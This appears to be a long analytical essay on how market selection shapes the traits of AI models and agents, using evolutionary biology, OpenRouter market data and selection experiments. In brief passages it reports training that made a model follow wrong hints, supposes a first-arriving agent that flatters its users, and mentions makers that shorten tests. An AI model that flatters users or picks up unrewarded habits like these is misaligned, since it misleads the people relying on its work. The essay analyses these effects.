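Training can create a correlated response before an agent reaches any market. In *Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training*, Soubki, Tan and Cranmer (2026) derive the Price equation for reinforcement learning, which makes a model's rewarded outputs more likely. The population is the set of possible outputs, and w is the factor by which one training step changes an output's probability. They trained a small language model on arithmetic questions with four possible answers, attached a hint from another person, and rewarded only correct answers. When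 a quarter of the hints or fewer were right, which is no better than guessing, wrong hints had almost no effect on the trained model. They also tested hints that were right three quarters and nine tenths of the time, and at each level two of three runs ended with a model that followed nearly every wrong hint.

Agreement with the hint became more common, though nobody had rewarded it, because it coincided with the right answer often enough. Summed over all of training, the selection term matched the measured change in hint-following to within 0.016. Soubki and colleagues present this as a way to account for past changes, not to forecast future ones.

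An experiment can show which trait caused an agent's success, but a correlation can't. In 1982 the biologist Malte Andersson trimmed the tails of some male widowbirds, an African species with half-metre tail feathers, and glued the trimmings onto others. The males with lengthened tails had more success in mating. Soubki and colleagues use the species to illustrate a trait that merely accompanies success, but Andersson's result suggests that long tails cause it, at least in mating, because he changed only the tails. A developer can run the same kind of test by changing one trait of an agent for a random half of its users and counting how many in each half keep using it.

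### Two markets and a control

Pilgrim and colleagues designed their arithmetic markets around the known link between length and accuracy. Every population began with reworded copies of a two-sentence prompt, which told the agent that it worked for an arithmetic-answering service and should submit a number. Claude Sonnet 4.6 did both the rewording and the arithmetic. Its rewording instructions allowed it to add or remove constraints and change the framing, but did not mention payment. They ran each of the three conditions ten times, with the same ten sets of questions, and the runs produced 1,751 prompts in all.

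| Average over ten runs | Errors cost money | Text cost money | No payments |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy, first to last round | 37% to 94% | 37% to 10% | 38% to 67% |
| Tokens per answer, first to last round | 312 to 443 | 309 to 160 | 310 to 383 |
| Agents replaced per round | 0.74 | 1.99 | 2 |
| Founding lineages left, out of 20 | 5.1 | 1.3 | 6.7 |
| Largest lineage's share at the end | 47% | 93% | 32% |

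Where errors cost money, the surviving prompts described "a rigorous mathematics assistant" and included an instruction to double-check its calculations. Prompts that survived where text cost money described "a silent calculator" and added that "silence is mandatory".

The market that charged for text put no price on accuracy, so direct selection on accuracy was zero. But accuracy correlated with answer length at 0.82 across all 1,751 agents. By Lande and Arnold's formula, selection that shortens answers by one standard deviation lowers accuracy by about 0.8 of a standard deviation.

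Accuracy rose by 29 points in the population without payments, where there was no selection, so comparing populations in the final round is a better measure of selection's effect than comparing the first round with the last. In the final round, selection had added 27 points where errors cost money and removed 57 where text cost money. The first-to-last comparison instead shows a gain of 57 points and a loss of 27, which makes the helpful effect look about twice as large as the harmful one when it was about half as large.

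This subtraction is rough because the population without payments replaced nearly three times as many agents as the market that fined errors, so rewording had more chances to change its prompts. Selection may therefore account for more than 27 of the points. The rise without payments may also be partly chance. After correcting for the twelve tests they made, Pilgrim and colleagues put the probability of a change this large occurring by chance at 0.117, above the usual threshold of 0.05. That result doesn't rule out an effect from rewording, and a 29-point rise would matter a great deal if it were real.

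The control also weakens the claim that selection made answers longer. Answers grew to 443 tokens where errors cost money, but they also grew to 383 in the control without payments, and the difference could easily be chance. Pilgrim and colleagues therefore attribute three of the four changes in the two markets to selection, but not the rise in length.

Lineages provide separate evidence of selection. In eight of the ten runs where text cost money, every final agent descended from a single founder. This never happened without payments, although the two conditions replaced agents at almost the same rate. Where errors cost money, an average of 5.1 founders still had descendants at the end, compared with 6.7 by chance. But that market replaced far fewer agents, so chance alone should have left more than 6.7 there.

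Pilgrim and colleagues tested one model on one kind of problem, and chose the population size, number of rounds and rewording instruction after a pilot. Their agents never traded or talked, and none of the markets combined a token price with a fine for errors. The experiment shows that a market can ruin a trait it doesn't price, but not how often real markets do so. Many buyers check the work they pay for, and the researchers expect agents that do poor work to do less well when buyers check. The finding applies most directly to work that nobody checks, such as a long summary of documents the buyer will never read.

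### Count runs, not agents

Pilgrim and colleagues calculated their probabilities from ten runs rather than from individual agents, because agents in one run descend from the same few founders and resemble one another. The final round without payments had 200 agents across the ten runs. If each agent were an independent trial, chance would produce a rise from 38% to 67% less than once in a million attempts. Calculated from the ten runs, the probability is 0.039 even before correction for multiple tests.

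Statisticians call this mistake pseudoreplication. *How to Do Statistical Evaluations in ECE/CS Papers* (2026), a guide for engineers and computer scientists, warns that it can make margins of error more than ten times too small. The guide's remedy is to find the level at which conditions are drawn independently and count units at that level. In a simulation, the unit is usually the run. In market data, it might be the buying company, or a whole country if everyone in it reads the same reviews.

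Agents without a common ancestor can also fail to be independent. Zheng, Luo and Luu (2026), in *Social Interaction Breaks Replicate Independence in Controlled-Clone LLM Agents*, put eight copies of one model through 30 rounds of conversation about a budget and then gave them an unrelated personality questionnaire. Their answers shifted about 0.18 points more on each personality factor than those of copies given the same briefing but no conversation. Copies that wrote alone for the same number of steps showed about three quarters of that shift, so much of it may come from a long history rather than from interaction. Agents that have talked still share a history, and Zheng and colleagues count each population as one observation.

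### Copying can imitate selection

Mutation bias can be much stronger than the arithmetic experiment suggests. In *Mutation Without Variation*, Gurkan, Stonedahl and Wilensky (2026) had language models rewrite a short program in chains of 300 successive rewrites and accepted every valid version, so none had an advantage. In 87% of the main test's 150 chains, the programs had fewer than 20 different structures. A conventional method that replaces random pieces of a program produced about 143 structures per chain.

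The recurring structures became common without competition. Similarly, if many developers use the same model to write and revise their agents, the agents may become more alike whether or not customers want the shared features.

The bias depends heavily on the instruction and the model. Asking for "a small mutation" led to an average of 1.7 different structures in 300 rewrites, while asking for "exploratory modifications" led to 140. Claude Sonnet 4 sometimes kept its first structure throughout, while GPT-5 Mini with reasoning reached as many as 225, although Gurkan and colleagues ran each model only once per instruction. All the programs were in a small language for moving an agent around a grid, so the exact figures may not carry over to ordinary code. The sensitivity to wording is still a good reason to give a neutral control the same model and instruction as the market it stands in for.

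Where records link each copy to its parent, a forecaster can measure the transmission term directly by comparing the two. This comparison can mislead when only successful agents are copied. In the paying markets, the parents came from the five most profitable agents, some of which may have been lucky with an early question. Copies of the lucky agents would then look worse than their parents, even if rewording had done no harm. Testing parent and copy on the same new questions would remove that error.

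### When the market runs only once

The market for coding agents has no neutral control, because nobody can rerun it without customers. A forecaster can still check whether a trait's share rises or falls steadily over time. *Classifying evolutionary forces in language change using neural networks* describes the frequency increment test, which rescales the change in share between each pair of successive counts so that drift, meaning chance alone, would give an average near zero. If the average is clearly above or below zero, drift is an unlikely explanation. Mutation bias and vendors' updates can also produce a steady trend, so such a result doesn't establish selection.

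A pattern that resembles drift does not prove drift either. *Stochasticity in cultural evolution* describes how researchers found that the popularity of dog breeds, songs and first names closely matched a model of random copying. Later work showed that other processes can produce the same distribution of popularity, and that breeds and names rise and fall in ways random copying would not predict.

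The test also needs many counts, because a single change doesn't show how much shares vary by chance. The two JetBrains figures for Codex, from January and the middle of the year, give only one change. Monthly counts over the same period would have given five or six.

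## Find out where an agent faces competition

An agent can gain users without taking them from another agent. If use of a coding agent doubles in a month, the agent may have won customers from rivals, replaced an older version from the same maker, or attracted people who had never used a coding agent. A forecaster has to know which of these happened, because different traits are likely to spread in each case.

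### The diversion test

Economists use the diversion ratio to measure how closely two products compete. When a product gets more expensive or disappears, the diversion ratio to an alternative is the share of its lost customers who move to that alternative. If a café closes and 70 of its 100 regulars start going to the café next door, the ratio is 70%. The ratio can also be calculated for a launch, as the share of the new product's use that each existing product would otherwise have had.

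Suppose a company's coding agent handles 400,000 tasks a week and its rivals' agents handle 600,000. Demand is growing, and without a launch these numbers are forecast to reach 440,000 and 660,000 in a month. The company then launches a second agent. A month later, the new agent handles 300,000 tasks a week, the older one 360,000 and the rivals 540,000. The older agent is 80,000 tasks below its forecast and the rivals are 120,000 below theirs. So 27% of the new agent's use came from the company's older agent, 40% came from rivals, and the remaining 33% was new demand.

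In a growing market, a simple before-and-after comparison would overstate how much of the new agent's use is new, because it leaves out the growth that existing products would have had without the launch. The older agent has lost only 40,000 tasks since the launch and the rivals 60,000, so the comparison would count two thirds of the new agent's use as new.

If most of an agent's use came from rivals, it has entered a saturated role. If most of it is new, the agent may be in a new niche or at a resource frontier, and launch figures cannot show which. The two differ in what would happen if the maker withdrew the agent. In a new niche, most of the tasks would go undone or return to people, because no other agent does them well. At a resource frontier, most users would switch to another agent, because they were joining a growing market that several products could serve. A long outage or a steep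 price rise shows roughly what users would do, but a short outage is weak evidence because many users wait it out.

| Where the new agent's use came from | Where it would go on withdrawal | Margin |
|---|---|---|
| Mostly rivals | Mostly rivals | Saturated role |
| Mostly new | Mostly nowhere | New niche |
| Mostly new | Mostly other agents | Resource frontier |
| Mostly its maker's older version | Mostly back to that version | None yet: the maker is updating its own product |

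Few launches will fit one row exactly. In the example, no source supplied more than half of the use.

### Model launches in 2025

The broadest evidence on launches concerns models rather than agents. It comes from *The Emerging Market for Intelligence* (Demirer, Fradkin and colleagues, 2025), which supersedes *Demand for LLMs* (Fradkin, 2025), an earlier analysis of three launches. Both use data from OpenRouter, a marketplace where developers can send requests to hundreds of models through one interface. OpenRouter publishes each model's daily tokens, its largest applications, and a breakdown of sampled requests by use. Demirer and colleagues collected these pages up to December 2025. They also had records from Microsoft's cloud service Azure, which show how much each customer firm used each model between July 2023 and June 2025. Azure's customers probably include more established companies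 than OpenRouter's do, but the only widely used models Azure offered were OpenAI's.

Demirer and colleagues studied six successful model launches on OpenRouter, plotting each new model's daily use against that of the five most popular existing models for 20 days before and after the launch. When Anthropic released Claude 3.7 Sonnet in February 2025, use of Claude 3.5 Sonnet fell by nearly as much as use of the new model rose, while use of OpenAI's GPT-4o and Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash barely changed. Claude 4 Sonnet displaced 3.7 in the same way, although many developers kept using 3.7. By the diversion test, Anthropic was mostly updating its own product with these launches.

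By contrast, Gemini 2.0 Flash, a fast and cheap model well short of the frontier, did not visibly reduce use of any of the comparison models. Its use climbed after its launch in February 2025, and total use of the platform rose with it. In August, xAI's Grok Code Fast 1 gained a very large share within a week, while the other leading models stayed on their previous trends. Demirer and colleagues conclude that Grok enlarged the market.

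That conclusion holds for OpenRouter but may not hold beyond it. The method works only if nothing else disturbed the market at the same time, and Fradkin also assumes that a launch does not bring people to OpenRouter from elsewhere. Grok Code Fast 1 may well have brought people in, because xAI made it free in Roo Code and struck deals with other coding applications. If a developer dropped a paid subscription to another agent to try it, their use would look like new demand in these data. Some of the use may also have happened only because the model was free.

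On Azure, the share of firms using the two most popular models was roughly flat until OpenAI released GPT-4o in May 2024, then immediately fell steeply. OpenAI dominated the service, so this was probably another case of a company replacing its own products.

### Losing share without losing users

Demirer and colleagues write that Grok Code Fast 1 gained market share from Google and Anthropic, but that usage trends for the other top models did not change. Both can be true, because usage added by a new model lowers the other models' share even if they lose no users.

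A case from autumn 2026 shows how much this matters for the diversion test. DeepSeek's V4.1 Flash handled 41 trillion of OpenRouter's 172 trillion tokens in the week of October 5 to 11 (Chu, 2026, *Led by DeepSeek, Chinese AI models take top five positions*). DeepSeek then released a successor, V4.1-Flash-1017, which already ranked first by the week ending October 25, with 33.6 trillion tokens (Yicai Global, 2026, *China's DeepSeek Ranks First in Call Volume on OpenRouter*). In the week of November 16 to 22, the successor handled 65 trillion tokens and the older version 15.4 trillion, out of 210 trillion (Liu, 2026, *中国大模型调用量连续30周第一！DeepSeek霸榜五周*).

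The table divides the successor's 65 trillion tokens by source under two assumptions about what would have happened without it.

| Source of the successor's use | If other models had kept their October volume | If they had kept their October share |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek's older version | 25.6 trillion (39%) | 34.7 trillion (53%) |
| All other models | 1.4 trillion (2%) | 30.3 trillion (47%) |
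| New use | 38.0 trillion (58%) | None |

On either assumption, a large part of the new version's use came from DeepSeek's older version. Rivals lost either almost nothing or nearly half, depending on who would otherwise have captured the platform's growth. Neither assumption is secure, since the older version's use had jumped by 60% in the October week alone. A forecaster with daily data could do better by projecting each model's trend up to the launch and reporting a range.

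Zhang, Zhang and Xu (2026), in *The Economic Depreciation of Artificial Intelligence Capital*, estimated each model version's weekly share of spending on OpenRouter from February 2024 to October 2026. The median frontier version (one in the top tenth for capability when it entered) lost half its share within twelve weeks of its initial rise and 96% within a year. Over the first year, newer versions from other companies accounted for about four fifths of the loss in token share, and the maker's own newer versions for 10–14%. The maker's portion rises to about a third if versions from one company are especially close substitutes for one another.

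The Claude launches look like exceptions to that pattern, at least in their first weeks. Claude 3.5 Sonnet had more than 80% of revenue on the platform in early 2025 and lost three quarters of that share within four weeks of its successor's release. A company can move its own customers within days, because they already trust the brand and only need to change a model name. Losses to rivals build up over many launches and are hard to see in a plot around a single launch.

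Zhang and colleagues also show why such plots can mislead. An established model's share fell by an average of 23% in the four weeks after a comparable rival launched, but it also fell by 21% in periods with no comparable launch. Rivals launch so often that there are almost no such periods to compare with, so they looked at which models gained the share that others lost, using versions at least six months old as a fixed reference point. The four-fifths figure depends on that age limit. Rivals account for 76–90% of the loss under most of the limits they tried, but only 53% when the reference versions must be at least a year old.

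Among frontier versions still on sale after a year, median revenue on OpenRouter was only 8% lower despite their falling share, because total spending had grown about twelvefold. OpenRouter in this period therefore resembled a resource frontier, where a model could keep nearly all its revenue and still become rare. Share is the better measure of selection because fitness is relative, but comparing the level of use with a forecast is a better way to tell whether anybody lost customers.

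### Turnover and the split between open and closed models

The leading models change quickly. In December 2025, the ten most used models on OpenRouter had about 60% of all tokens. The same ten had about 30% in September and none in February, before any of them had come out. In their introduction, Demirer and colleagues give 20% for four months earlier, which would be August. Both figures could be right, since the share was rising, but the 30% is safer to use because the data section ties it to a named month. Among the companies behind the models, Anthropic, Google and xAI each led at some point in the year.

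The paper's two accounts of open models, whose weights anyone can download, are harder to reconcile. The introduction says their share of tokens was "consistently below 30%". In the later section, it rises from about 25% in January 2025 to 45% in August, then returns to 25% by December. The later section's figures are better for forecasting because they follow the plotted series and fit the introduction's remark that open models gained share until August. A student thesis, *Substitution Across LLM API Products in the OpenRouter Market* (Lisk, 2026), found an open share of 25% over the six months to late February 2026.

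The ranking changed again in 2026. In late November 2025, eight of the nine most used models came from outside China, and one of xAI's Grok models was first. Liu reports that a year later, six of the top nine were Chinese, and weekly volume had grown from 7.18 trillion tokens to 210 trillion. A 2025 forecast that treated the leading models' traits as settled would have been out of date within months.

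High turnover does not mean that every model competes with every other. Demirer and colleagues estimate by regression that open models cost 87% less than closed models with the same benchmark score. If buyers saw the two as close substitutes, most should have switched to open models. Those who haven't may distrust unfamiliar suppliers, have privacy concerns, or value qualities that the benchmarks miss.

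Lisk estimated that when one product's price changed, demand shifted about 15 times as strongly towards products in the same group (open or closed) as towards products in the other group. The statistical margin is 10 to 49 times, and the estimate becomes unstable if the market outside OpenRouter is much larger than Lisk assumed. Even the low end suggests that a forecaster should check before putting open and closed models into one saturated role.

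### Different uses are different markets

The test can also give different results for different uses of the same model. On OpenRouter in late 2025, no model led in every use. Programming requests went to models with an average score of 0.51 on a combined benchmark and translation requests to models averaging 0.32, while the best available model scored above 0.7. Buyers paid an average of $1.40 per million input tokens for search-engine optimisation, against $0.17 for translation and $0.16 for legal work.

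Economists often measure concentration by squaring each seller's percentage share and adding up the squares. A monopoly scores 10,000 and four equal sellers score 2,500. Most individual uses were more concentrated than OpenRouter as a whole. Demirer and colleagues found scores of 3,000 to 5,000 in programming, health and marketing, about what two or three equal sellers would produce. Translation scored close to 8,000. A model with a small share of the whole market could therefore dominate the use being forecast.

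Concentration at one moment doesn't show how secure the leaders are. Zhang and colleagues found that a frontier version's share of tokens halved in about nine weeks in programming and about seven months in role-play, where people talk with invented characters. In translation, its share didn't decline on average over the first year, partly because adoption was continuing. Programming therefore looks much more saturated than translation, even though a few models dominate both roles.

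Buyers also reward capability more strongly in some uses than in others. Zhang and colleagues estimate that in programming, a model one standard deviation more capable than an otherwise identical rival would have about 20 times the rival's share. In trivia, it would have less than twice the rival's share, and the data are compatible with no advantage.

### How readily buyers move

Competition may also select on price. The usual measure of how strongly it does so is the price elasticity, the percentage change in use that goes with a 1% change in price. Demirer and colleagues' best estimate is −1.11. It compares companies that host the same open model, so capability is constant and only price and quality of service vary. At that elasticity, a host that cut its price by 10% would gain about 12% more tokens but only about 1% more revenue. Whether the lower price made the host fitter would depend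 almost entirely on whether fitness is measured in tokens or revenue.

Some of this response comes from OpenRouter's software, which chooses a host partly by price, rather than from buyers. The estimate is also weak evidence of how buyers switch between models. In *State of AI* (2026), a study of 100 trillion tokens by OpenRouter and the investment firm a16z, models priced 10% lower had only 0.5–0.7% more use. That figure compares models of different quality, and the better ones tend to cost more, so it understates how buyers would respond if one model became cheaper. Lisk estimates an elasticity of −0.78 for groups of similar models from the same company, though a different assumption about the size of the market changes it to −1.10. Together these estimates suggest that buyers respond to price, but not so strongly that they all choose the cheapest model.

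Using several models could make switching easier, because a firm already running a second model can shift work to it in an afternoon. The share of Azure customers using more than one model in a month rose from about a quarter in mid-2023 to nearly half in mid-2025. Most of these multi-model firms still used a single model for over 90% of their work, which Demirer and colleagues interpret as a sign that they were trying out the others.

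Other counts seem to show much more mixing, but they don't show how many users divide their work between models or suppliers at any one time. Fradkin found that the coding agents Cline and Roo Code and two chat applications each drew on several models, but each application has many users, and each user might use only one model. *The Cross-Section of Stock Returns and AI Exposure* (Borri, Liu and Tsyvinski, 2026) reports that, by April 2026, the average OpenRouter account had used more than five models and 70% of accounts had used at least two suppliers. Those totals cover up to two years, so the 70% would include any account that switched suppliers once.

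When a firm that runs nearly all its work on one model switches to another, that counts as one decision, however many tokens move. Zhang and colleagues found that model versions lost share within the applications that used them, not because those applications lost out to other applications. So the relevant decision was usually made by an application's developers or users when they chose a different model.

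### From models to agents

Borri and colleagues estimate that OpenRouter carries about 2% of the world's AI tokens and that it probably overrepresents developers and sophisticated users. Its users are also likely to switch models more than most, since they chose a marketplace built for switching. Elsewhere in the market, switching could be faster or slower. A company with its own consumer application can change every user's default model overnight, while a large firm that has tested a model for months may keep it after better ones appear.

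Consumers may also want different things than developers do. Caoui (2025) analysed votes from a site where people compare two anonymous answers to their own question, and found that their preferences varied mainly over style, such as tone, length and layout (*Estimating Consumer Preferences for LLMs*). After OpenAI replaced GPT-4o with the more capable GPT-5, it brought the older model back because users still preferred its style. The replacement was a small withdrawal test of the kind described above, and it showed that for some users GPT-5 was not a close substitute.

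A model's share of tokens can differ greatly from its share of revenue. In November 2026, DeepSeek's V4.1-Flash-1017 handled 31% of OpenRouter's tokens, but Liu reports that it received 5.2% of spending on the largest category of coding work, compared with 22% for Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5. Token counts can also misrepresent how many tasks a model completes. If two models solve the same problem and one writes twice as much, that model will appear to be used twice as much. A forecaster who measured fitness in tokens could then conclude that buyers favour long answers when they are indifferent to length.

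Figures for models also don't show whether the agents built on them are gaining or losing users. When Roo Code's users switched to the free Grok model, they were still using Roo Code, which may have benefited from the switch. The launch studies are therefore useful for forecasting a model's own traits, but forecasting how agents ask for permission requires the same kind of figures for applications.

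OpenRouter publishes some of these figures, though only for applications that agree to disclose their use. In the week before April 11, 2025, Fradkin counted 315 billion tokens for Cline and 232 billion for Roo Code. Roo Code's closure in May 2026 was a withdrawal test on a whole agent. A forecaster could project the use of Cline, Kilo and other coding agents from their trends before the announcement, then see how far each rose above its projection in the following weeks. If Cline and Kilo together gained most of the use Roo Code lost, the three were competing in a saturated role. If that use went to terminal agents, the role included more than editor extensions. If most of it left OpenRouter, the forecaster could not tell from the data whether those developers had stopped using agents or had subscribed to one elsewhere.

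## Predict what spreads in a new niche

An agent in a new niche competes mainly with the option of using no agent. People choose it because it does something they need and could not get before, even if it is expensive and awkward to use. Biologists have studied similar situations in animals that reach empty islands and bacteria that reach fresh broth, and their experiments suggest which traits to expect.

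### Ecological opportunity

A species has an ecological opportunity when it reaches conditions in which it can survive and diversify. The ornithologist David Lack described how the ancestors of Darwin's finches reached the Galápagos and found plenty of food, varied places to live, and no competitors. Their descendants evolved beaks of different shapes for different foods. When one lineage splits like this into several forms, each suited to its own way of living, biologists call it an adaptive radiation.

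Wellborn and Langerhans (2014), in *Ecological opportunity and the adaptive diversification of lineages*, argue that a lineage diversifies in an empty niche only if it meets two conditions. It must be able to persist there (niche availability), and its traits must be mismatched to the new conditions in a way that favours more variety within the lineage (niche discordance). Without that mismatch, a species can occupy the niche without changing. Sea sticklebacks that colonise a lake, for example, meet different predators, and selection favours fewer armour plates there than in the sea.

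A forecaster can check the same two conditions for agents. Suppose a company offers its coding agent to accountants. If enough of them keep paying for it, the niche is available. If the agent already suits them all, it will spread there unchanged. But if auditors want a version that never alters a figure and bookkeepers want one that corrects errors by itself, selection favours two modified versions, and the lineage should diversify.

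### Still and shaken broth

In 1998 the biologists Paul Rainey and Michael Travisano tested whether ecological opportunity causes populations to diversify. They grew identical populations of the bacterium *Pseudomonas fluorescens* in vials of broth. They left some vials still, which gave the bacteria different places to live, with more oxygen at the surface than below. They shook the other vials constantly, which kept conditions uniform.

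Within three days the bacteria in the still vials had diversified into three main types. The ancestral "smooth" type lived in the liquid. "Wrinkly spreaders" stuck together in a mat at the surface, where they could reach both oxygen and food. "Fuzzy spreaders" seemed to live at the bottom, although *Experimental evolution in biofilm populations* notes that they were later found to form rafts at the surface that repeatedly collapse and sink. No new types appeared in the shaken vials.

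Rainey and Travisano then took ten populations that had diversified for a week and used each to start two new ones, one still and one shaken. Over the next two weeks, the still populations stayed diverse, while the shaken ones quickly lost their diversity. The shaken populations became diverse again when they went back to still conditions.

Competition kept the types in balance. When Rainey and Travisano introduced each type into a population of another, at about one cell to a hundred, the rare type's share grew in five of the six pairings. Wrinkly spreaders, for instance, do well while rare, but once they are common their mat becomes too heavy and sinks.

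Specialised agents should likewise last only while people choose agents separately for each task. An agent for medical notes and another for court records can both survive if hospitals and courts buy separately. If one government office chooses a single agent for both tasks by its average score across them, it removes that separation, much as shaking did.

The three main types appeared in every still vial, so a forecaster may be able to predict which roles agents will fill in a new niche. The details are harder to predict. Minor types differed from vial to vial. The whole pattern was also much less regular in vials a hundredth of the size, partly because smaller populations produced fewer mutants. Outcomes may be similarly irregular in a niche with few entrants.

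### The advantage of arriving first

A priority effect occurs when the outcome of competition depends on who arrived first. Stroud, Delory and colleagues (2024), in *Priority effects transcend scales and disciplines in biology*, distinguish two ways early species affect later ones: using up resources (niche preemption) and changing the conditions (niche modification). Preemption hurts later species, but modification can help them, as when desert shrubs shade smaller plants. Similarly, the first AI agent in a niche may take most of the customers but also teach them how to use such agents, which makes a second one easier to sell.

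In *Immigration history controls diversification in experimental adaptive radiation*, Fukami, Beaumont and colleagues (2007) showed that a small difference in timing can greatly affect how much a population diversifies. They put the smooth ancestor into still vials and added one type of wrinkly spreader at different times. When they added it after a day or more, the ancestor had already begun to diversify, and it produced about as many types as it did alone. When they added it after only six hours, the ancestor produced hardly any new types. Its mutants still appeared, but the added wrinkly spreader already occupied the surface.

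A specialist can win a new niche because it started with more cells, even if it is no better than its rivals. Fukami and colleagues compared four kinds of wrinkly spreader whose colonies looked different. The four did equally well when they started in equal numbers, but any one of them dominated when it started with a thousand times as many cells as each of the others. The look of the winner's colonies became common too, although it hadn't helped the winner.

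The founder's incidental traits can therefore spread with it. If the first agent that can reliably complete customs forms also flatters its users, flattery will become common in that niche even if customers only wanted the forms. It would have been rare if a blunter agent had arrived first. In the terms used earlier, flattery is a correlated trait in this niche.

How long such effects last varies. In the bacterial experiment, the effect of arrival time on the number of types had disappeared by day 30, after the researchers had begun mixing the vials and moving samples to fresh broth every five days. *Founder Effects Persist Despite Adaptive Differentiation* (Kolbe, Leal and colleagues, 2012) reports a more durable effect on limb length in lizards on small, scrubby islands that a hurricane had recently cleared of lizards. The populations adapted to their new surroundings, but differences inherited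 from their founders persisted. For agents, too, later selection may modify a founder's traits without erasing them.

### What to predict

In a new niche, selection should strongly favour agents that meet the unmet need and agents that arrive early. Until rivals arrive, it should only weakly favour low cost and polish.

For example, suppose 90% of the people who need a task done use the only agent that can do it, and 10% go without. In the logit model, which economists often use for choices between products, a small price cut raises an agent's use by a percentage proportional to the share of people who don't yet choose it, here 10%. If an equally good rival arrives at the same price, each agent gets 47% of people and about 5% still go without. Now 53% don't choose the first agent, so the same price cut raises its use by about five times as large a percentage as before.

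An agent that does the task badly can gain far more from improving. If 10% of people use it, a change that raises that share to 90% multiplies its use by nine.

But the model treats price and ability alike, so selection on cost is weak only when the agent is clearly worth its price. If customers value the finished work at $10 and the agent charges $9.50, cost matters from the first day, even if the agent has no rival.

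A head start can outweigh faster growth. Suppose a niche has about 11,500 potential users. The first agent starts with ten users and doubles them every week. Four weeks later a second agent arrives, also with ten users, and doubles them every six days. Ten weeks after the first agent started, it has 10,240 users, the second has 1,280, and the niche is full. The second agent was fitter, because it grew faster, but it has only 11% of the market. Whether it catches up depends on how easily the first agent's users can switch.

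A maker's later agents can inherit whatever made an early release possible, such as a reusable code base or a habit of shortening tests, but not the early arrival itself. New niches may therefore favour makers that test less, unless early customers can detect the resulting faults.

### Which early users stayed

If meeting an unmet need matters so much, people should stay with the first model that meets their need when other models appear. *State of AI*, the December 2025 study by OpenRouter and a16z, offers a partial test. It sorts each model's users into cohorts. *The Cinderella “Glass Slipper” Effect* (Aubakirova, 2025) defines a cohort as the people who started using a model in the same month, and its retention as the percentage of them who are still active in a later month. Someone who skips a month and returns counts again, so retention can rise. Retention counts people rather than tokens,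 so it would still include someone who had moved nearly all their work to other models.

| Model | Early users | Later users |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 4 Sonnet | About 40% of the May 2025 cohort active after five months | Left faster |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | About 40% of the June 2025 cohort active after five months | Left faster |
| GPT-4o Mini | The July 2024 launch cohort stayed | All later cohorts fell away |
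| Gemini 2.0 Flash, Llama 4 Maverick | No lasting group | No lasting group |
| DeepSeek's R1 and V3 | No stable launch group | Some users left and came back |

Aubakirova, who works at a16z and led the study, gives slightly different figures in the essay: almost 35% for Gemini 2.5 Pro after five months, and roughly 40% for Claude 4 Sonnet after four. The 40% is therefore best treated as approximate.

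The study compares a lasting fit between a model and a task to Cinderella's glass slipper. Developers with an unsolved problem try each new model until one fits, then stop looking. People who come later have less demanding problems or have already solved them elsewhere, so they keep trying other models. On this account, Gemini 2.0 Flash and Llama 4 Maverick formed no lasting group of users because they were only good enough at things other models could already do.

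That pattern fits the prediction, but the evidence for an unmet need is largely circular. The researchers could not read users' requests. They inferred from the high retention that the models had made new kinds of work possible, then used the new work to explain the retention. Early users may also differ from later ones in ways unrelated to the model. A developer who adopts a model in its first weeks may have more work for it than one who tries it in the autumn.

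Claude 4 Sonnet is a doubtful example of a new niche because its launch mostly displaced Anthropic's previous model, as the plots by Demirer and colleagues showed. Many users in the May cohort were therefore probably already using Claude, and they may have stayed because they trusted Anthropic.

The follow-up on later cohorts is also short. The data end in November 2025, so they cover two months for people who joined in September and only one for those who joined in October. A fair comparison would measure every cohort at the same point after joining, such as one month.

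### Fit or lock-in

Aubakirova gives two reasons why users stay with a model, and they lead to different forecasts. The model may do the work better than the alternatives (fit), or users may have built software and habits around it, so that switching would take engineering work and risk worse results (lock-in). In the study, fit leads to lock-in, so high retention doesn't show which one is keeping users. If fit keeps them, a better model should win them over, but if lock-in does, the founding model's traits can persist after better ones have appeared.

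New users can help separate lock-in from better fit, because they have nothing to switch from. Suppose a rival now does a task better. If existing users stay with the first model while new users choose the rival, lock-in is the more likely explanation. If both groups choose the first model, it probably still fits their needs best. The comparison works only if the two groups have similar tasks and budgets.

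The available evidence suggests that lock-in on OpenRouter is limited. DeepSeek's returning users were evidently free to leave, and presumably came back because the model suited them or was cheap. Zhang and colleagues found that the median frontier version lost 96% of its peak share within a year, which also suggests that loyal early users do not protect a model for long. Lock-in may be stronger for whole agents, which can hold a company's files, permissions and working routines.

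The companies behind the study have commercial interests in this question. Aubakirova designed the analysis and wrote the paper at a16z, which invests in AI companies and so has a stake in the idea that an early lead lasts. OpenRouter, which supplied the data and three of the five authors, runs the marketplace under study. These interests are a reason to be cautious about the paper's advice to founders and investors, though they don't make its retention figures wrong.

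A model can also succeed without keeping its early users. Gemini 2.0 Flash was used about two thirds as much as Claude 3.7 Sonnet, at 7% of the price per token. None of its user cohorts lasted, but new users replaced those who left. Its launch did not visibly displace rivals, which fits either a new niche or a resource frontier, and the heavy turnover makes the frontier more likely. Retention therefore helps to identify the margin, but fitness depends on total use.

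### Whether competition alone makes specialists

In the bacterial experiments, competition pushed one lineage into several niches. *Emergent Specialization in Learner Populations* (Li, 2026) argues that competition alone can do the same to software. In the paper's algorithm, NichePopulation, eight learners used real data to forecast things such as cryptocurrency prices, weather and air pollution. Conditions changed from round to round, for example between rising, falling, flat and volatile markets. Each learner chose one of five forecasting methods, and the most accurate learner won the round. The same eight learners stayed for all 500 rounds, so any specialization came from learning rather than selection.

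Each learner had a set of preferences, which recorded how strongly it was associated with each condition. Li measured specialisation with an index based on entropy, a measure of how evenly something is spread:

index = 1 − H/log R

H is the entropy of a learner's preferences and R is the number of conditions. The index is 0 if the learner prefers all conditions equally and 1 if it prefers only one. In some runs a learner also received a bonus in its favourite condition. The last column converts the average index into a more familiar figure, assuming four conditions and equal preferences for the other three.

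| How the learners behaved | Average index | Weight on the favourite condition |
|---|---|---|
| Chose methods at random | 0.127 | 53% |
| Competed without a bonus | 0.329 | 70% |
| Competed with a bonus of 0.3 | 0.747 | 92% |

Competition without the bonus raised the specialisation index well above the random level, but it accounts for only about a third of the rise from 0.127 to 0.747. The bonus, which directly rewards specialising, accounts for the rest. Li nonetheless calls competition the cause of specialisation and the bonus an accelerant.

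Part of the result also follows from the learning rule, because only the winner of a round learns anything. A learner that happens to win in a rising market becomes more likely to choose the same method in the next rising market, while a learner that has never won there still picks at random. Early luck can therefore grow into a lasting advantage. The preferences are also a record of wins. With four conditions, a learner's first win raises its weight on that condition from 25% to about 30%, and a loss never lowers it.

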